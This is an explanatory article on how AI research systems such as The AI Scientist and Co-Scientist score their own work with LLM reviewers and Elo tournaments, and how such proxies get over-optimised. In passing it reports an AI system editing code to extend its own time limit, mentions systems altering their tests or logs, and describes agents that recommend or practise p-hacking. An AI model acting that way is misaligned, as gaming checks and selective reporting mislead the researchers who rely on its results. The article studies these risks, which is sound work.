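# Automated reviewers and hypothesis tournaments as internal reward in AI scientist systems

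## Why AI scientist systems score their own work

An AI scientist system uses language models to carry out several stages of research, such as proposing ideas, running experiments and writing papers. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu et al., 2024) presented one of the first systems to go all the way from an idea to a finished manuscript. Sakana AI developed it with university researchers, and it works on machine learning, where experiments run entirely on a computer. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2025) described a Google system that proposes and ranks hypotheses, mostly in biomedicine, and leaves the laboratory work to people. These systems can produce more ideas and papers than anyone can read, so their designers have language models score the output. The scores help determine what the system keeps and what it works on next.

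A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict the next token, a unit roughly the size of a short word. It writes by repeating this prediction, and by itself it only produces text. An agent is a language model plus software that turns the text into actions. The software runs the model's code or sends its search query, then feeds the result back as new input so the model can continue. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of the field by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), counts a system as an autonomous research agent only if the system, not a person, selects the next action within at least one stage of research.

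### One run, from idea to paper

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026), the *Nature* paper on The AI Scientist, gives enough detail to show where selection happens.

A run begins with the model writing research proposals, each with a title, a motivation and an experiment plan, and adding them to a growing archive. Most of them will never become papers, so the system has to choose which to pursue. In the version that starts from human-written code, the model scores its own ideas out of ten for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. It also searches a literature database for up to ten rounds and discards ideas that are too similar to published work.

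The newer version, which writes its code from scratch, then runs its experiments as a tree in which each node is one attempt, with its script, results and plots. In one run, the goal was to stop an image classifier from relying on shortcuts, such as the colour of a digit instead of its shape. The first node built a set of handwritten digits with misleading colours, and later nodes fixed a crash, rebalanced the data and added two more image collections. The system marks a node as buggy if its code crashes or a second model finds fault with its plots. A language model picks which of the working nodes to extend, based on measured performance, the course of training and the quality of the plots. The tree grows in four stages: a first working version, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove or vary parts of the method to see which of them matter. At the end of each stage, a model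 picks one node as the starting point for the next, and the search abandons the other branches.

Writing the paper involves smaller choices, such as which earlier work to cite. An automated reviewer, a language model instructed to review and score papers, then recommends acceptance or rejection. A further choice is which finished papers to submit. For their trial at a conference workshop, Lu and colleagues made this choice by hand, and they had also selected promising output by hand at every earlier stage.

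A person could make these choices in principle, but there are too many to make by hand. The 2024 preprint by Lu and colleagues estimated that the system could produce hundreds of papers a week at under $15 each. At two hours a review, one reader would need fifteen working weeks to review three hundred finished manuscripts. A run of the newer version can last more than 15 hours, and anyone who wanted to approve each node would have to be available throughout. The *Nature* paper describes automatic evaluation of the output "at scale" as a central challenge for this reason.

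A measurement is enough to judge some research. *autoresearch*, a program by Andrej Karpathy, changes a piece of training code, trains briefly, and keeps the change only if a chosen metric improves. Proof-checking software provides an even better test for mathematics. But *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) points out that the metric doesn't show which directions to abandon or which results deserve a closer look. No program computes whether an idea is interesting or a paper is sound, so designers ask a language model, called an LLM judge in this role.

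A survey by Ding and colleagues suggests that few AI scientist systems wait for an outside check instead of scoring their own work. In their sample, nine systems used results to determine the next step. In seven, the trigger was internal, such as a metric, a benchmark score or an automated reviewer. An eighth was described as having such a loop, but without evidence of how it worked. Only CAMEO, a materials-science platform older than language-model agents, used a physical measurement to decide what to try next. These labels are rough. A second coder, working from abstracts, agreed on the level of autonomy in only half of a ten-system sample. People were still involved at one or more points in 21 of the 24 runnable systems, though sometimes they only supplied the topic.

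### Five uses of a score

A review score of 6 out of 10 can do very different jobs, depending on what the software does with it.

It may do nothing to the system at all. *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026) uses several language models as reviewers to compare research systems from outside. Lu and colleagues used their own reviewer in the same way, to compare versions of The AI Scientist built on older and newer models. This is measurement. (Developers who then keep the better-scoring version are selecting on the score all the same, only more slowly.)

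Scores are also used to decide which finished papers to keep. The 2024 preprint by Lu and colleagues proposed using reviews to choose which papers enter a permanent archive. In *ScientistTwo* (2026), a meta-review agent judges whether a manuscript is ready to submit and sends it back if it isn't.

A review can also serve as feedback for revision. In *ScientistTwo*, a separate review agent criticises the draft before the final verdict, and a rebuttal agent runs further experiments in response. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a similar setup, in which the research agent continues its work using a critique it requested and a review. Revision fits papers to the reviewer's preferences more strongly than filtering does, because each draft moves towards what the reviewer asks for. This improves the paper if the reviewer asks for the right things.

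AI scientist systems can use scores to steer a search before the work is finished. The AI Scientist does this when it chooses nodes in its tree, and Co-Scientist does it through a tournament in which hypotheses compete in pairs and the results feed back into later hypotheses. The drawback is that an idea that scores badly early on never gets developed, so nobody finds out whether the score was wrong.

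Last, scores can be used to train a model. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely.

An internal reward is a score that the system produces and uses to decide what to keep (filtering), revise (revision), explore further (steering) or learn from (training). These uses differ in how strongly the score affects the system. Filtering selects among things the system would have written anyway, while revision and steering shape the work itself. Only training changes the model's weights and so carries the judge's preferences into every later run.

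### Proxies, and the case of p-hacking

Each of these scores is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want from research, which is something like true and useful findings. Proxies caused problems in science well before language models. The p-value is the probability of seeing data at least as extreme as the observed data if no real effect existed, and by convention many fields call a result significant when it falls below 0.05. Journals favor significant results, so researchers who need publications have a reason to get their p-values below that threshold. *Big little lies*, a compendium of the ways they do this, defines p-hacking broadly as anything a researcher does to turn a non-significant p-value into a significant one.

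Researchers can report misleading results without committing fraud. *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a lecture on research practice, gives the example of a team that looks for a link between two mental abilities and measures one of them in four ways. If no link exists, each test has a 5% chance of coming out significant. The chance that all four come out negative is 0.95⁴, or 81.5%, which leaves an 18.5% chance of at least one false positive. With twenty independent tests, that chance would be 64%. The team then reports the measure that "worked", with a p-value that means much less than it appears to.

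This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines a proxy as hackable if it can rank two courses of action in the opposite order from the true goal. Despite the name, reward hacking doesn't require intent and can result from picking the highest-scoring of many honest attempts.

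Over-optimisation means selecting or training on a proxy so strongly that the proxy keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. For example, a team that reports the best of five hundred analyses will have a much lower p-value than if it had reported the best of five, but its finding is no more likely to be true. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires further gains on the proxy to lower the true reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that over-optimisation can result from reinforcement learning or from picking the best of many samples by an imperfect score, which doesn't change the model's weights.

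Gaming a proxy may do less harm than one would fear, because a proxy can be gamed a good deal and still be a roughly accurate guide. In *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science*, Head, Holman and colleagues (2015) text-mined the literature and concluded that p-hacking is widespread but that its effect seems weak compared with the real effects being studied.

*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026), an account of AI agents that help people run and analyse online experiments, notes that analysts' limited hours used to restrict the search for significance but no longer do. In some sessions the agent itself recommended p-hacking, such as removing the readings from unfavourable days.

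*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) measured how prior beliefs affect the results AI agents report when they can try many statistical models. The researchers gave each agent a dataset, a question and a short paragraph of prior belief, for instance that immigration does or does not erode support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds and then reported one. Nobody told the agents to aim for a particular result. Groups with opposing beliefs got nearly the same results in the first round, but their results diverged over the following rounds, and the choice of which model to report widened the gap further. On the immigration question, the groups still reached opposite conclusions after the researchers shuffled the data so that no true relation remained. One analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

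It is more worrying for AI scientist systems that an AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reported analyses (86%), and that majorities of human experts passed 31 of the 40 they checked. The reviewers saw a summary of the reported analysis, as a reader of a published paper would, and most of the analyses were defensible on their own. The fault lay in post-hoc selection, the choice of which result to report after seeing which one looks best, and a reviewer who reads only the final report has little chance of catching it.

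Miao and colleagues planted the beliefs and asked for 100 models, so their experiment shows what can happen but is weak evidence of how often it does. Other evidence is mixed. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) asked agents for the most statistically compelling result in the data from a famous economics paper. GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the numbers looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 used the same specification throughout. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) followed agents through two research projects, with a review of all their code, and found no significant reward hacking. Those agents started with marketable claims but gave them up for negative results.

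### When approved results become premises

A wrong paper does little damage if nobody reads it, but it does more if later research builds on it. Jeff Clune, a professor at the University of British Columbia and a lead author of the *Nature* paper, said in UBC Computer Science's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* that he hopes for "entire scientific communities of AI agents", in which each discovery could build on the system's own earlier ones. The AI Scientist's 2024 design allowed a small version of this, since its prompt for a new idea can include the archive of old ideas and their review scores.

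In such a community, later findings could rest on a wrongly approved result. Suppose one approved result in ten is false, and a new finding needs five earlier ones to be true. If the errors are independent, all five are true only 59% of the time. Errors from a single judge are unlikely to be independent, because a judge that approves one kind of bad argument will keep approving it. Ding and colleagues describe the same problem within a single run, where an unsound hypothesis can use up all the experiments before anyone notices.

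Human scientists also build on mistaken results, and they discover some of the mistakes when later work that relies on them fails. A community of AI agents might do the same if the internal reward favours agents that report such failures over agents that work around them.

### The kinds of evidence

Researchers can study internal scores using several kinds of evidence, each suited to a different question. Design documents, meaning developers' papers and code, can show where a score enters a system and what it controls. Theory can show how selection by an imperfect judge should affect quality, given assumptions about the judge's errors. Agreement studies compare a model's scores with those of human reviewers, and can show how well the model reproduces human judgement, including its faults. In outcome tests, someone carries out the chosen ideas or experts assess the chosen work, which can show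 whether high scores picked out better research. Attacks on judges can show how far a score will move when the underlying research stays the same. In optimisation experiments, a system revises its work or trains against a judge while researchers track a separate measure of quality, which can show whether the score and that measure diverge. Case reports of systems that altered their own time limits, tests or logs can show that such behaviour occurs, but not how often.

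## How The AI Scientist reviews and selects its own work

The AI Scientist's developers have described it in three papers. Lu and colleagues published the original design as a preprint in August 2024. Yamada, Lange and colleagues presented a substantial redesign in *The AI Scientist-v2* in April 2025. In the current account, a *Nature* paper from March 2026, Lu and colleagues cover both designs. They call the original version template-based, because a person gives it a small working program to modify, and the newer one template-free, because it writes its own code from the start.

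In the template-based version of The AI Scientist, a model rates its own ideas, but the experiments run one after another and no model chooses among them. The template-free version drops the ratings and uses several models to choose among experiments. In both versions, the Automated Reviewer reviews the finished paper.

### Judging ideas

In the template-based version, the model rates its own ideas from 1 to 10. The prompt instructs it to be "cautious and realistic", but this apparently has little effect. One run in the 2024 preprint was on grokking, in which a neural network suddenly starts to generalise long after memorising its training data. Claude Sonnet 3.5's first six ideas in that run all scored 8 or 9 for interestingness, 7 or 8 for feasibility and 7 to 9 for novelty. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the model overestimates its ideas. Even without that bias, ratings this close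 together would do little to separate good ideas from bad ones.

This may not matter much, because the ratings are little used. The preprint mentions no minimum rating that an idea must reach. The model reads the archive of earlier ideas and their ratings before it writes the next one, so the ratings may slightly influence what it writes.

The literature check has more influence because it can discard an idea. The model writes a query for Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, reads the abstracts of the top ten results, and then searches again or gives a verdict. Its instructions are to be a harsh critic and to call an idea novel if it has searched enough without finding a paper that overlaps significantly. A model that searches poorly and misses an overlapping paper will therefore conclude that the idea is new.

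Across the three research topics in the preprint, Claude Sonnet 3.5 judged 146 of its 154 ideas original (95%), while Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, judged 108 of its 154 original (70%). Lu and colleagues point out that these rates are hard to compare because each model assessed its own ideas. Claude's higher rate may reflect more original ideas or more lenient judging.

In the template-free version, the model searches the literature while it is still writing the proposal, and must do so at least once before finalising an idea. Between drafts, it is prompted to reconsider the proposal's quality, novelty and feasibility. The model gives no numerical scores, and its judgements are mostly used to revise the proposal. Yamada and colleagues then chose three ideas themselves, from a pool of about forty, for the papers they sent to a conference workshop.

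### Judging experiments

The template-based version plans up to five experiments and runs them in order, changing the plan as results come in. If the code fails, the coding model gets the error message and up to four attempts to fix the code. Each experiment has a two-hour limit, which the system sometimes tried to extend by editing the code. Every change builds on the previous one. Yamada and colleagues found that this often led to short-sighted experimentation, so they replaced the linear process with the tree search.

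The AI Scientist's search method comes from AIDE, a program for machine-learning engineering. AIDE uses a measured score for each node, such as accuracy on held-out data, to decide which nodes to work on. That suits an engineering task with one number to improve. In The AI Scientist, a language model chooses the nodes instead.

At each step the system picks several nodes to work on in parallel. With a preset probability it takes a buggy node and tries to repair it. Otherwise GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, chooses among the working nodes. Claude Sonnet 4, from Anthropic, then writes the plan and code for a child node that should improve on its parent. Another OpenAI model, o3, criticises the code after it has run, and the system stores the critique with the node's metrics, plots and error messages. (These are the models in the *Nature* paper. The 2025 version used older ones for some of the same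 jobs.)

GPT-4o also checks the plots, and an unclear label or a missing legend is enough to make a node count as buggy. A node that fails stays in the tree with the criticism attached, so that a later attempt can fix the plot. The check mainly provides feedback for revision, but it also steers the search a little, because fixing a legend uses up an attempt that could have gone to another experiment. A well-drawn plot of a flawed experiment can pass. GPT-4o considers plot quality again when it decides which of the working nodes to extend.

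Measured performance is a more reliable basis for that choice, but it can also mislead. In the 2024 language-modelling runs, a few ideas leaked information about the tokens the model was supposed to predict, which lowered its measured error without making it better at prediction. A judge that looks at metrics and plots would favour such a node. The critique from o3 might catch the leak, since o3 reads the code, but Lu and colleagues do not report in their main text how often it catches such errors.

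Each of the four stages has its own tree. Yamada and colleagues allowed up to 21 nodes in the first stage and 12 in each of the others, with an hour of running time per node. The first stage ends once a basic prototype runs, and the last two end when the computing budget runs out. An LLM evaluator then chooses one of the leaf nodes, which are the nodes at the ends of the branches. This is probably the most consequential judgement in a run, because everything later builds on the chosen node.

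After choosing a node, the system repeats its experiment several times with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in training) and reports the mean and standard deviation. This is a good safeguard against a node winning because of a lucky seed, since its average over new seeds should then fall towards its true level. It doesn't guard against a node winning because the search tried many datasets or measures, since the repeats keep those choices fixed. The *Nature* paper also describes no step for reversing the choice if the repeats give worse results.

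During writing, GPT-4o checks each figure against its caption and the text that refers to it, and the writing model revises the manuscript in response. The table lists the judgements in the order they occur, along with what each is used for.

| Judgement | Model | Consequence | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of ideas (template-based only) | The model that wrote the idea | The ratings enter the archive that the model reads before its next idea | Weak steering |
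| Literature check | The model that wrote the idea | The system drops or reworks ideas too close to published work | Filtering, revision |
| Code critique (template-free only) | o3 | The system stores the critique with the node | Revision |
| Plot check (template-free only) | GPT-4o | The system marks the node as buggy and may try to repair it | Revision, some steering |
| Choice of nodes to extend (template-free only) | GPT-4o | New experiments build on the chosen nodes | Steering |
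| Choice at the end of a stage (template-free only) | An LLM evaluator | The next stage starts from one node | Steering |
| Figure and caption check (template-free only) | GPT-4o | The writing model revises the paper | Revision |
| Automated Reviewer | GPT-4o in 2024, o4-mini in 2026 | The developers compare versions of the system | Measurement |

None of these judgements trains a model.

### The Automated Reviewer

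The Automated Reviewer's prompt describes the model as a reviewer for a prestigious venue and includes the reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The model fills in a form with a summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions, limitations and any ethical concerns. It also scores the paper's soundness, presentation and contribution, gives an overall score from 1 to 10, rates its confidence, and recommends acceptance or rejection. The 2024 prompt also included an instruction to give bad scores and reject the paper if it was bad or the model was unsure.

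The system generates five reviews of each paper. In the 2024 setup, the prompt included one example review, and the model then had up to five rounds to reread and improve its own review. In a final call, the model acts as area chair, the person at a conference who weighs a paper's reviews and recommends a decision. It merges the five reviews into one meta-review, with instructions to look for consensus.

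The five reviews all come from one model with one prompt, so they are independent, as Lu and colleagues call them, only in the sense that no review draws on another. In 2024 the temperature, which sets how much randomness enters the output, was very low, at 0.1. Five such reviews can average out random variation, but if the model overrates a certain kind of paper, all five probably will. This fits the tests in the preprint, where combining five reviews could make the scores less variable but did not make the decisions noticeably more accurate.

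The same overall score also means different things from different models. The team counted a 6 from GPT-4o as an acceptance, which is roughly the average score of accepted papers. For Claude Sonnet 3.5, they had to set the threshold at 8 because its scores were so high.

The reviewer sees the manuscript and not the code or the logs, and the 2024 version worked from extracted text, so it couldn't see the figures either. Lu and colleagues went through one review in detail. The paper proposed a change to diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise, and reported better results on simple two-dimensional datasets. The team found several faults:

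- A layer meant to enlarge the input for one part of the network did not, in effect, enlarge it.
- The paper named graphics chips that the system hadn't used.
- The paper described a change from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement", on a measure where lower is better.

The Automated Reviewer gave the paper a 5 and rejected it. Most of its criticisms would apply to many papers, such as too little theory, too few datasets and heavy use of computing power. The review did include a request for more detail about the enlarging step, and the team concluded that it had only partially identified the real shortcomings. Its list of weaknesses omitted the false improvement, which was visible in the paper's text.

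The rejection was defensible, which might be enough if the review is used only for measurement or filtering. But the review would be a poor basis for revision, because a system that followed it would add theory and datasets and could leave all three faults in place.

### Where the reviews go

The 2024 design feeds reviews of finished papers back to the model before it generates new ideas. Lu and colleagues also mention that a review could help improve the paper being reviewed.

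In the reported runs, the team left the loop out and generated around fifty ideas per run without waiting for reviews. This let them process the ideas in parallel and pay for idea generation only once. They describe this as a departure from the design and say it did not lower the average review score. That result supports the shortcut but raises some doubt about the loop, because if reviews of earlier papers had improved later ideas, leaving them out should have lowered the score. The preprint gives no numbers for this comparison, so the effect may have been too small to notice. It also reports no results from revising papers in response to their reviews.

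In the *Nature* paper, Lu and colleagues use the Automated Reviewer chiefly to compare configurations of the system, so it has little or no influence on what happens within a run. Yet it is the judge they tested most carefully. They compared its decisions on past conference papers with those of human reviewers and found it about as consistent with them as human reviewers are with each other. Their main text and methods report no similar test of the models that check the plots, choose which nodes to extend and pick the winner of each stage. Those models' judgements act as internal reward and determine which experiments appear in the papers the Automated Reviewer assesses.

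### Scores rise with newer models and larger searches

Lu and colleagues ran The AI Scientist with a series of language models, from GPT-4 to mid-2025 models such as Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and had the Automated Reviewer score the papers. Papers written with later models scored higher. In a linear fit, the models' release dates account for about half of the variation in scores (R² = 0.517). Each point on the plot is an average over six papers for the template-free version and only three for the template-based one.

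The reported p-value is below 0.00001, but this probably makes the trend look more certain than it is. The plot has about thirteen points, and an R² of 0.517 with that many points would give a p-value of around 0.006. The calculation seems to have treated every paper as a separate observation. Papers written with the same model share its release date and tendencies, so extra papers add less information than an extra model would. The plot also mixes the two versions of the system. If the newer models ran mostly in the template-free version, some of the rise could come from the redesign.

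Sakana AI called this result a "clear scaling law" in its announcement of the *Nature* paper. The term usually refers to a formula that predicts performance from a measured quantity, such as computing power or the amount of training data. Release date isn't such a quantity, though it tends to correlate with several of them.

The team also varied computing effort directly by running tree searches of 5 to 30 experimental nodes (n = 30 at each size). Larger searches led to higher scores, but the averages stayed between roughly 3.2 and 4.0, while the average paper accepted at NeurIPS gets about a 6 from human reviewers. Both experiments used the template-free version on the same two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, so it isn't clear that the trends would hold across machine learning more widely.

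### Why the trends need an outside check

The reviewer's score would rise if the research got better, but also if the research stayed the same and the papers matched the reviewer's preferences more closely. A higher score alone doesn't show which of these happened.

Newer models write more fluently, and the Automated Reviewer judges only the manuscript. When people write papers, polish is some evidence of careful work, since both take effort. A language model can write a polished paper even when the experiments went badly, so a reviewer that does well on human papers may do worse on generated ones. Sakana AI compared the reviewer with human decisions on conference submissions about AI, and takes the result to suggest that it is as reliable as people at scoring "newly written AI papers". The trends, however, concern papers written by AI, which that comparison did not cover.

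A search with thirty nodes has more chances of a lucky result than one with five. GPT-4o favours nodes with good metrics and plots, and the Automated Reviewer may well favour papers that report strong results and present them clearly. A larger search could then raise the score just by giving the system more results to choose from. The judges may also have similar preferences simply because GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini all come from OpenAI.

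The developers still have a reasonable case for believing the trends. The Automated Reviewer compared well with human decisions even on papers from after its training data ended, so it wasn't just remembering old decisions. Human reviewers at a workshop accepted one of the system's papers without knowing which submissions were AI-generated. Lu and colleagues also cite measurements, made without an automated paper reviewer, in which the length of the tasks that AI systems can reliably complete doubled about every seven months. Models that improved so much at long tasks probably also write better papers.

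The 2024 preprint offers some further support. Lu and colleagues read the generated papers and ranked Claude Sonnet 3.5 first and GPT-4o second, in line with most of the automated scores. Although the reviewer then ran on GPT-4o, it scored Claude's papers above GPT-4o's on all three topics, which is evidence against a strong bias towards its own model's writing. Part of this test was easy, because the papers from the two weakest models often lacked sections or results. A larger search raises scores by less than one point in total, and a reviewer that can spot a missing section may not be able to measure a difference that small.

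No step in the described runs selects papers by the Automated Reviewer's score, so the papers were not directly optimised against it. Over-optimisation is therefore less of a concern here than in a system that uses the reviewer as a reward. But the trends also don't show how the score would behave if a system selected papers by it.

Human reviewers could check the trends directly by scoring the thirty papers from the smallest searches and the thirty from the largest, without knowing which group each paper came from. At two hours a paper, this would take one person only 120 hours, or three working weeks. Someone could also rerun the experiments on new data, which would test the results instead of the write-up. The *Nature* paper reports neither check for these trends. The workshop trial involved only three papers, all from the template-free version, which is too few to show whether quality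 rises with the model or with the size of the search.

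## How Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses by tournament

Co-Scientist runs no experiments of its own, so it has no error rate or training curve to help it choose which ideas to develop. It can judge a hypothesis only by its text and by what it finds in papers and databases. Gottweis and colleagues therefore rank hypotheses in a tournament. A language model compares two hypotheses at a time and picks the better one, and the system uses the results to give each hypothesis an Elo rating, a method devised for ranking chess players.

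The team first described Co-Scientist in a February 2025 preprint, and *Nature* published the current account on 19 May 2026. Most of the detail on how matches work, including some of the prompts, comes from the preprint. Google's later descriptions list the same six agents.

### One hypothesis, from proposal to research overview

Suppose a researcher asks for existing drugs that might also work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. A Supervisor agent breaks this goal into tasks and assigns them to the six specialised agents, which can work in parallel. All the agents run on Gemini, Google's language model, with different instructions.

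The Generation agent searches the web for relevant papers and writes a hypothesis, for instance that a drug approved for another disease would slow leukaemia cells by blocking a pathway they depend on. It can also come up with hypotheses by simulating a discussion between experts.

Next, the Reflection agent reviews the hypothesis. A quick first review, without search tools, discards ideas that are plainly wrong or unoriginal, and a fuller review searches the literature. Another kind of review splits the hypothesis into its assumptions and checks each one separately. The drug hypothesis assumes, among other things, that leukaemia cells need the pathway and that the drug can block it at a dose patients can tolerate. If an assumption fails, the agent considers whether the hypothesis could still hold without it. According to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), the announcement of the *Nature*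 paper, most of the system's computation goes into this kind of verification. The system checks claims against the literature and against databases such as ChEMBL (drug-like molecules) and UniProt (proteins).

The hypothesis then enters the tournament with a rating of 1200. A thousand hypotheses would make 499,500 pairs, so the Ranking agent has to select which matches to run. It is more likely to pair similar hypotheses, and it prioritizes new and highly ranked ones. The Proximity agent identifies similar hypotheses and arranges them in a graph. It also removes duplicates, according to Google Cloud's product documentation, *Accelerate research and development with Co-Scientist agent*. The drug hypothesis would therefore probably compete against hypotheses about other drugs that act on the same pathway.

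In a match between lower-ranked hypotheses, the model reads both hypotheses and their reviews, then names the better one in a single response. The prompt includes an instruction to ignore numerical scores in the reviews, since scores from separate reviews may not be comparable.

To compare two top-ranked hypotheses, the model instead simulates a panel of experts who debate them, usually for three to five turns, and then gives a verdict. Because one model writes all the parts, the debate is closer to one model reasoning at length than to a contest between two advocates. Spending more effort on the top-ranked hypotheses makes sense because they have the most influence on what the system does next. However, a hypothesis has to get through shorter comparisons first, so a good one that loses a few of them early on may never reach a debate.

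If the drug hypothesis does well, the Evolution agent builds new hypotheses from it. It might add support from the literature, simplify the idea, combine it with another, or use it as inspiration for a quite different one. The original stays in the tournament, and the new version enters with a rating of 1200 and has to win its own matches. This protects a good hypothesis from a bad revision, at least if the judge can tell which version is better.

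The Meta-review agent reads the reviews and debates and summarizes patterns in which hypotheses win and lose. The system adds this summary to the other agents' prompts for the next round. If many drug hypotheses lost because they didn't mention a dose, later ones would probably mention one. No model weights change, so the summary affects new hypotheses only while it stays in the prompts. At the end, the Meta-review agent writes a research overview for the scientist, who can also add hypotheses or reviews earlier in the process.

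### From matches to ratings

Elo's method has two steps. Before a match between A and B, it uses their current ratings, Ra and Rb, to calculate A's expected score:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

If there are no draws, this is simply the probability that A wins. After the match, A's rating becomes:

R' = R + K(S − E)

S is A's actual score: 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a draw. K sets how far a single match can move a rating. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, used the conventional K = 32 to rank conference papers, and we can use the same value here as an illustration.

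Two hypotheses that both start at 1200 each have an expected score of 0.5. The winner gains 32 × 0.5 = 16 points and moves to 1216, and the loser drops to 1184. A hypothesis at 1400 has an expected score of 0.76 against one at 1200, so it gains only about 7.7 points if it wins but drops 24.3 if it loses. A 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 76% of the time, and a 400-point lead to about 91%.

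A hypothesis's rating therefore estimates how often the judge will prefer it to the others in the same tournament. Its quality affects the rating only insofar as the judge recognises it. A 1500 for one research goal also can't be compared with a 1500 for another, because the opponents were different.

One reason to run a tournament instead of asking the model for a score out of ten is that direct scores bunch together, as they did when The AI Scientist rated its own ideas. Huang and Zhou had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, assess 232 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. With direct ratings, 97% of the scores fell between 6 and 8, and 87 papers tied for the highest score, so picking the best twenty would have meant choosing at random among those 87. An Elo tournament with about ten comparisons per paper spread the papers out much more.

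The tournament didn't put the papers in a better order, though. Its Elo scores had a correlation of 0.41 with human scores, compared with 0.42 for direct rating. Huang and Zhou also tested both methods on the full set of 11,513 submissions, adjusting each method's cut-off to reject the right share of papers. Direct rating agreed slightly better with the human decisions and needed about a quarter as many calls to the model. So a tournament will break ties, but the judge may have no real basis for breaking some of them. This is fairly weak evidence about Co-Scientist, because its judge reads reviews based on literature searches, while GPT-4o-mini saw only titles and abstracts in these tests.

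### What a rating can hide

Suppose the judge picks the more confidently worded of two equally good ideas 64% of the time. A 64% win rate corresponds to a rating gap of 400 × log10(0.64/0.36), or about 100 points. Confident wording would then raise an idea's rating as much as a real improvement that wins 64% of matches, and nobody could tell the two apart from the ratings.

The feedback loop could make this worse. If the Meta-review agent detects that confidently worded hypotheses win, the other agents may start writing that way. Once every hypothesis is worded confidently, the 100-point advantage disappears from the ratings, but the overconfidence remains. A factual mistake that all the hypotheses share doesn't show up in the ratings either, because it puts none of them at a disadvantage.

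Elo matches also conserve points, because the winner gains what the loser loses. If every hypothesis enters at 1200, the average rating stays at 1200 however good the hypotheses are. Removing low-rated duplicates would raise the average a little without improving the ideas. The average therefore can't show progress, so one has to look at the highest ratings, which can rise for several reasons.

Weak newcomers can raise an idea's rating even if the idea hasn't improved. The idea at 1400 gains 7.7 points for beating a new entrant at 1200. Normally it would lose these points again through occasional defeats, since it needs to win about 76% of such matches to stay at 1400. But if the newcomers get worse and it starts to win 90% of these matches, its rating will climb towards 1580, raising the best rating in the tournament.

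Chance will also push the top ratings up. If every hypothesis were equally good and the judge picked winners by coin toss, with random pairings and K = 32, a rough calculation gives the settled ratings a standard deviation of a little over 50 points. The highest of ten such ratings would be around 1280 on average, and the highest of a hundred around 1330. Growing the tournament from ten hypotheses to a hundred would therefore raise the top rating by about 50 points without any improvement in the hypotheses.

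Pairing similar hypotheses can make ratings hard to compare across lines of research. If drug hypotheses were compared only with each other, and gene-therapy hypotheses likewise, each group would average 1200 even if one was far more promising. Co-Scientist only makes matches between similar hypotheses more likely, so there should also be some matches across groups, and how well these correct the ratings depends on how many there are. The advantage of pairing similar hypotheses is that the judge can focus on the few points where they differ.

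### The reported gains

Gottweis and colleagues used Elo ratings to study whether more computing time leads to better hypotheses. They divided the work on each of 203 research goals into ten equal time buckets and found that the highest rating and the average of the ten highest both rose over time.

The curve may be rising because the hypotheses are getting better. This is plausible because later hypotheses benefit from more literature searches and more criticism, and the Evolution agent can start from ideas that have already survived some scrutiny. A larger pool and hypotheses that increasingly suit the judge could also produce some of the rise, and the curve alone isn't enough to separate these explanations.

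A control run could show how much feedback and revision contribute to the rise in ratings. The Generation agent would write the same number of hypotheses without seeing any feedback, and the Evolution agent would be switched off. If the top ratings rose nearly as much, feedback and revision would explain little of the increase. Any remaining difference could still reflect the judge's preferences, so it would also help if experts compared hypotheses from the first and last buckets without knowing which was which. The team does report that higher ratings were associated with correct answers on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, which is some evidence that the judge responds to more than style.

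Seven experts wrote 15 open research goals in their own fields, along with their best guesses at a solution. The researchers used Elo to rate these guesses, Co-Scientist's hypotheses and the answers of other models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Given enough time, Co-Scientist's hypotheses overtook the other models' answers and the experts' guesses in Elo rating. Some of the other reasoning models were competitive while using much less computation.

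The main problem with these results is that they are self-rated, as Google itself said. Co-Scientist had revised its proposals over several rounds in response to the kind of judge that then rated them, while the others had not. Revision may have improved the proposals, and they may really be the best, but that judge's ratings are not a neutral way to find out. The experts were probably at a further disadvantage, because a person's best guess is likely to be shorter and less polished than a proposal that an AI system has been rewriting for hours. Fifteen goals is also a small sample, and all the models compared date from early 2025 or before.

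### Elo as a reward, and the comparison with Go

Co-Scientist optimises for Elo to some extent, although nobody trains Gemini to raise its ratings. In that sense, Gottweis and colleagues are correct to state that Elo is not the direct optimisation target.

The Evolution agent builds on highly rated hypotheses, and the Meta-review agent turns the reasons for wins and losses into advice. The ratings also affect which hypotheses get further matches and which get a full debate. The system therefore uses the ratings to decide what to keep, revise and explore further, which makes them an internal reward. Gao and colleagues found that picking the best of many samples can be enough to cause over-optimisation. Co-Scientist optimises more strongly than that, because it also writes new hypotheses based on the winners.

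To see how this could add up, suppose one hypothesis in ten is worded confidently, and that this wording wins 64% of matches between equally good ideas. In each round, the system pairs hypotheses at random, and every new hypothesis copies the style of a winner. The share with confident wording would rise from 10% to about 13% after one round and to over half after nine, without any training or instruction to aim for a high rating. The real system is more complicated, since its literature checks may hold back overstated claims and old hypotheses stay in the pool.

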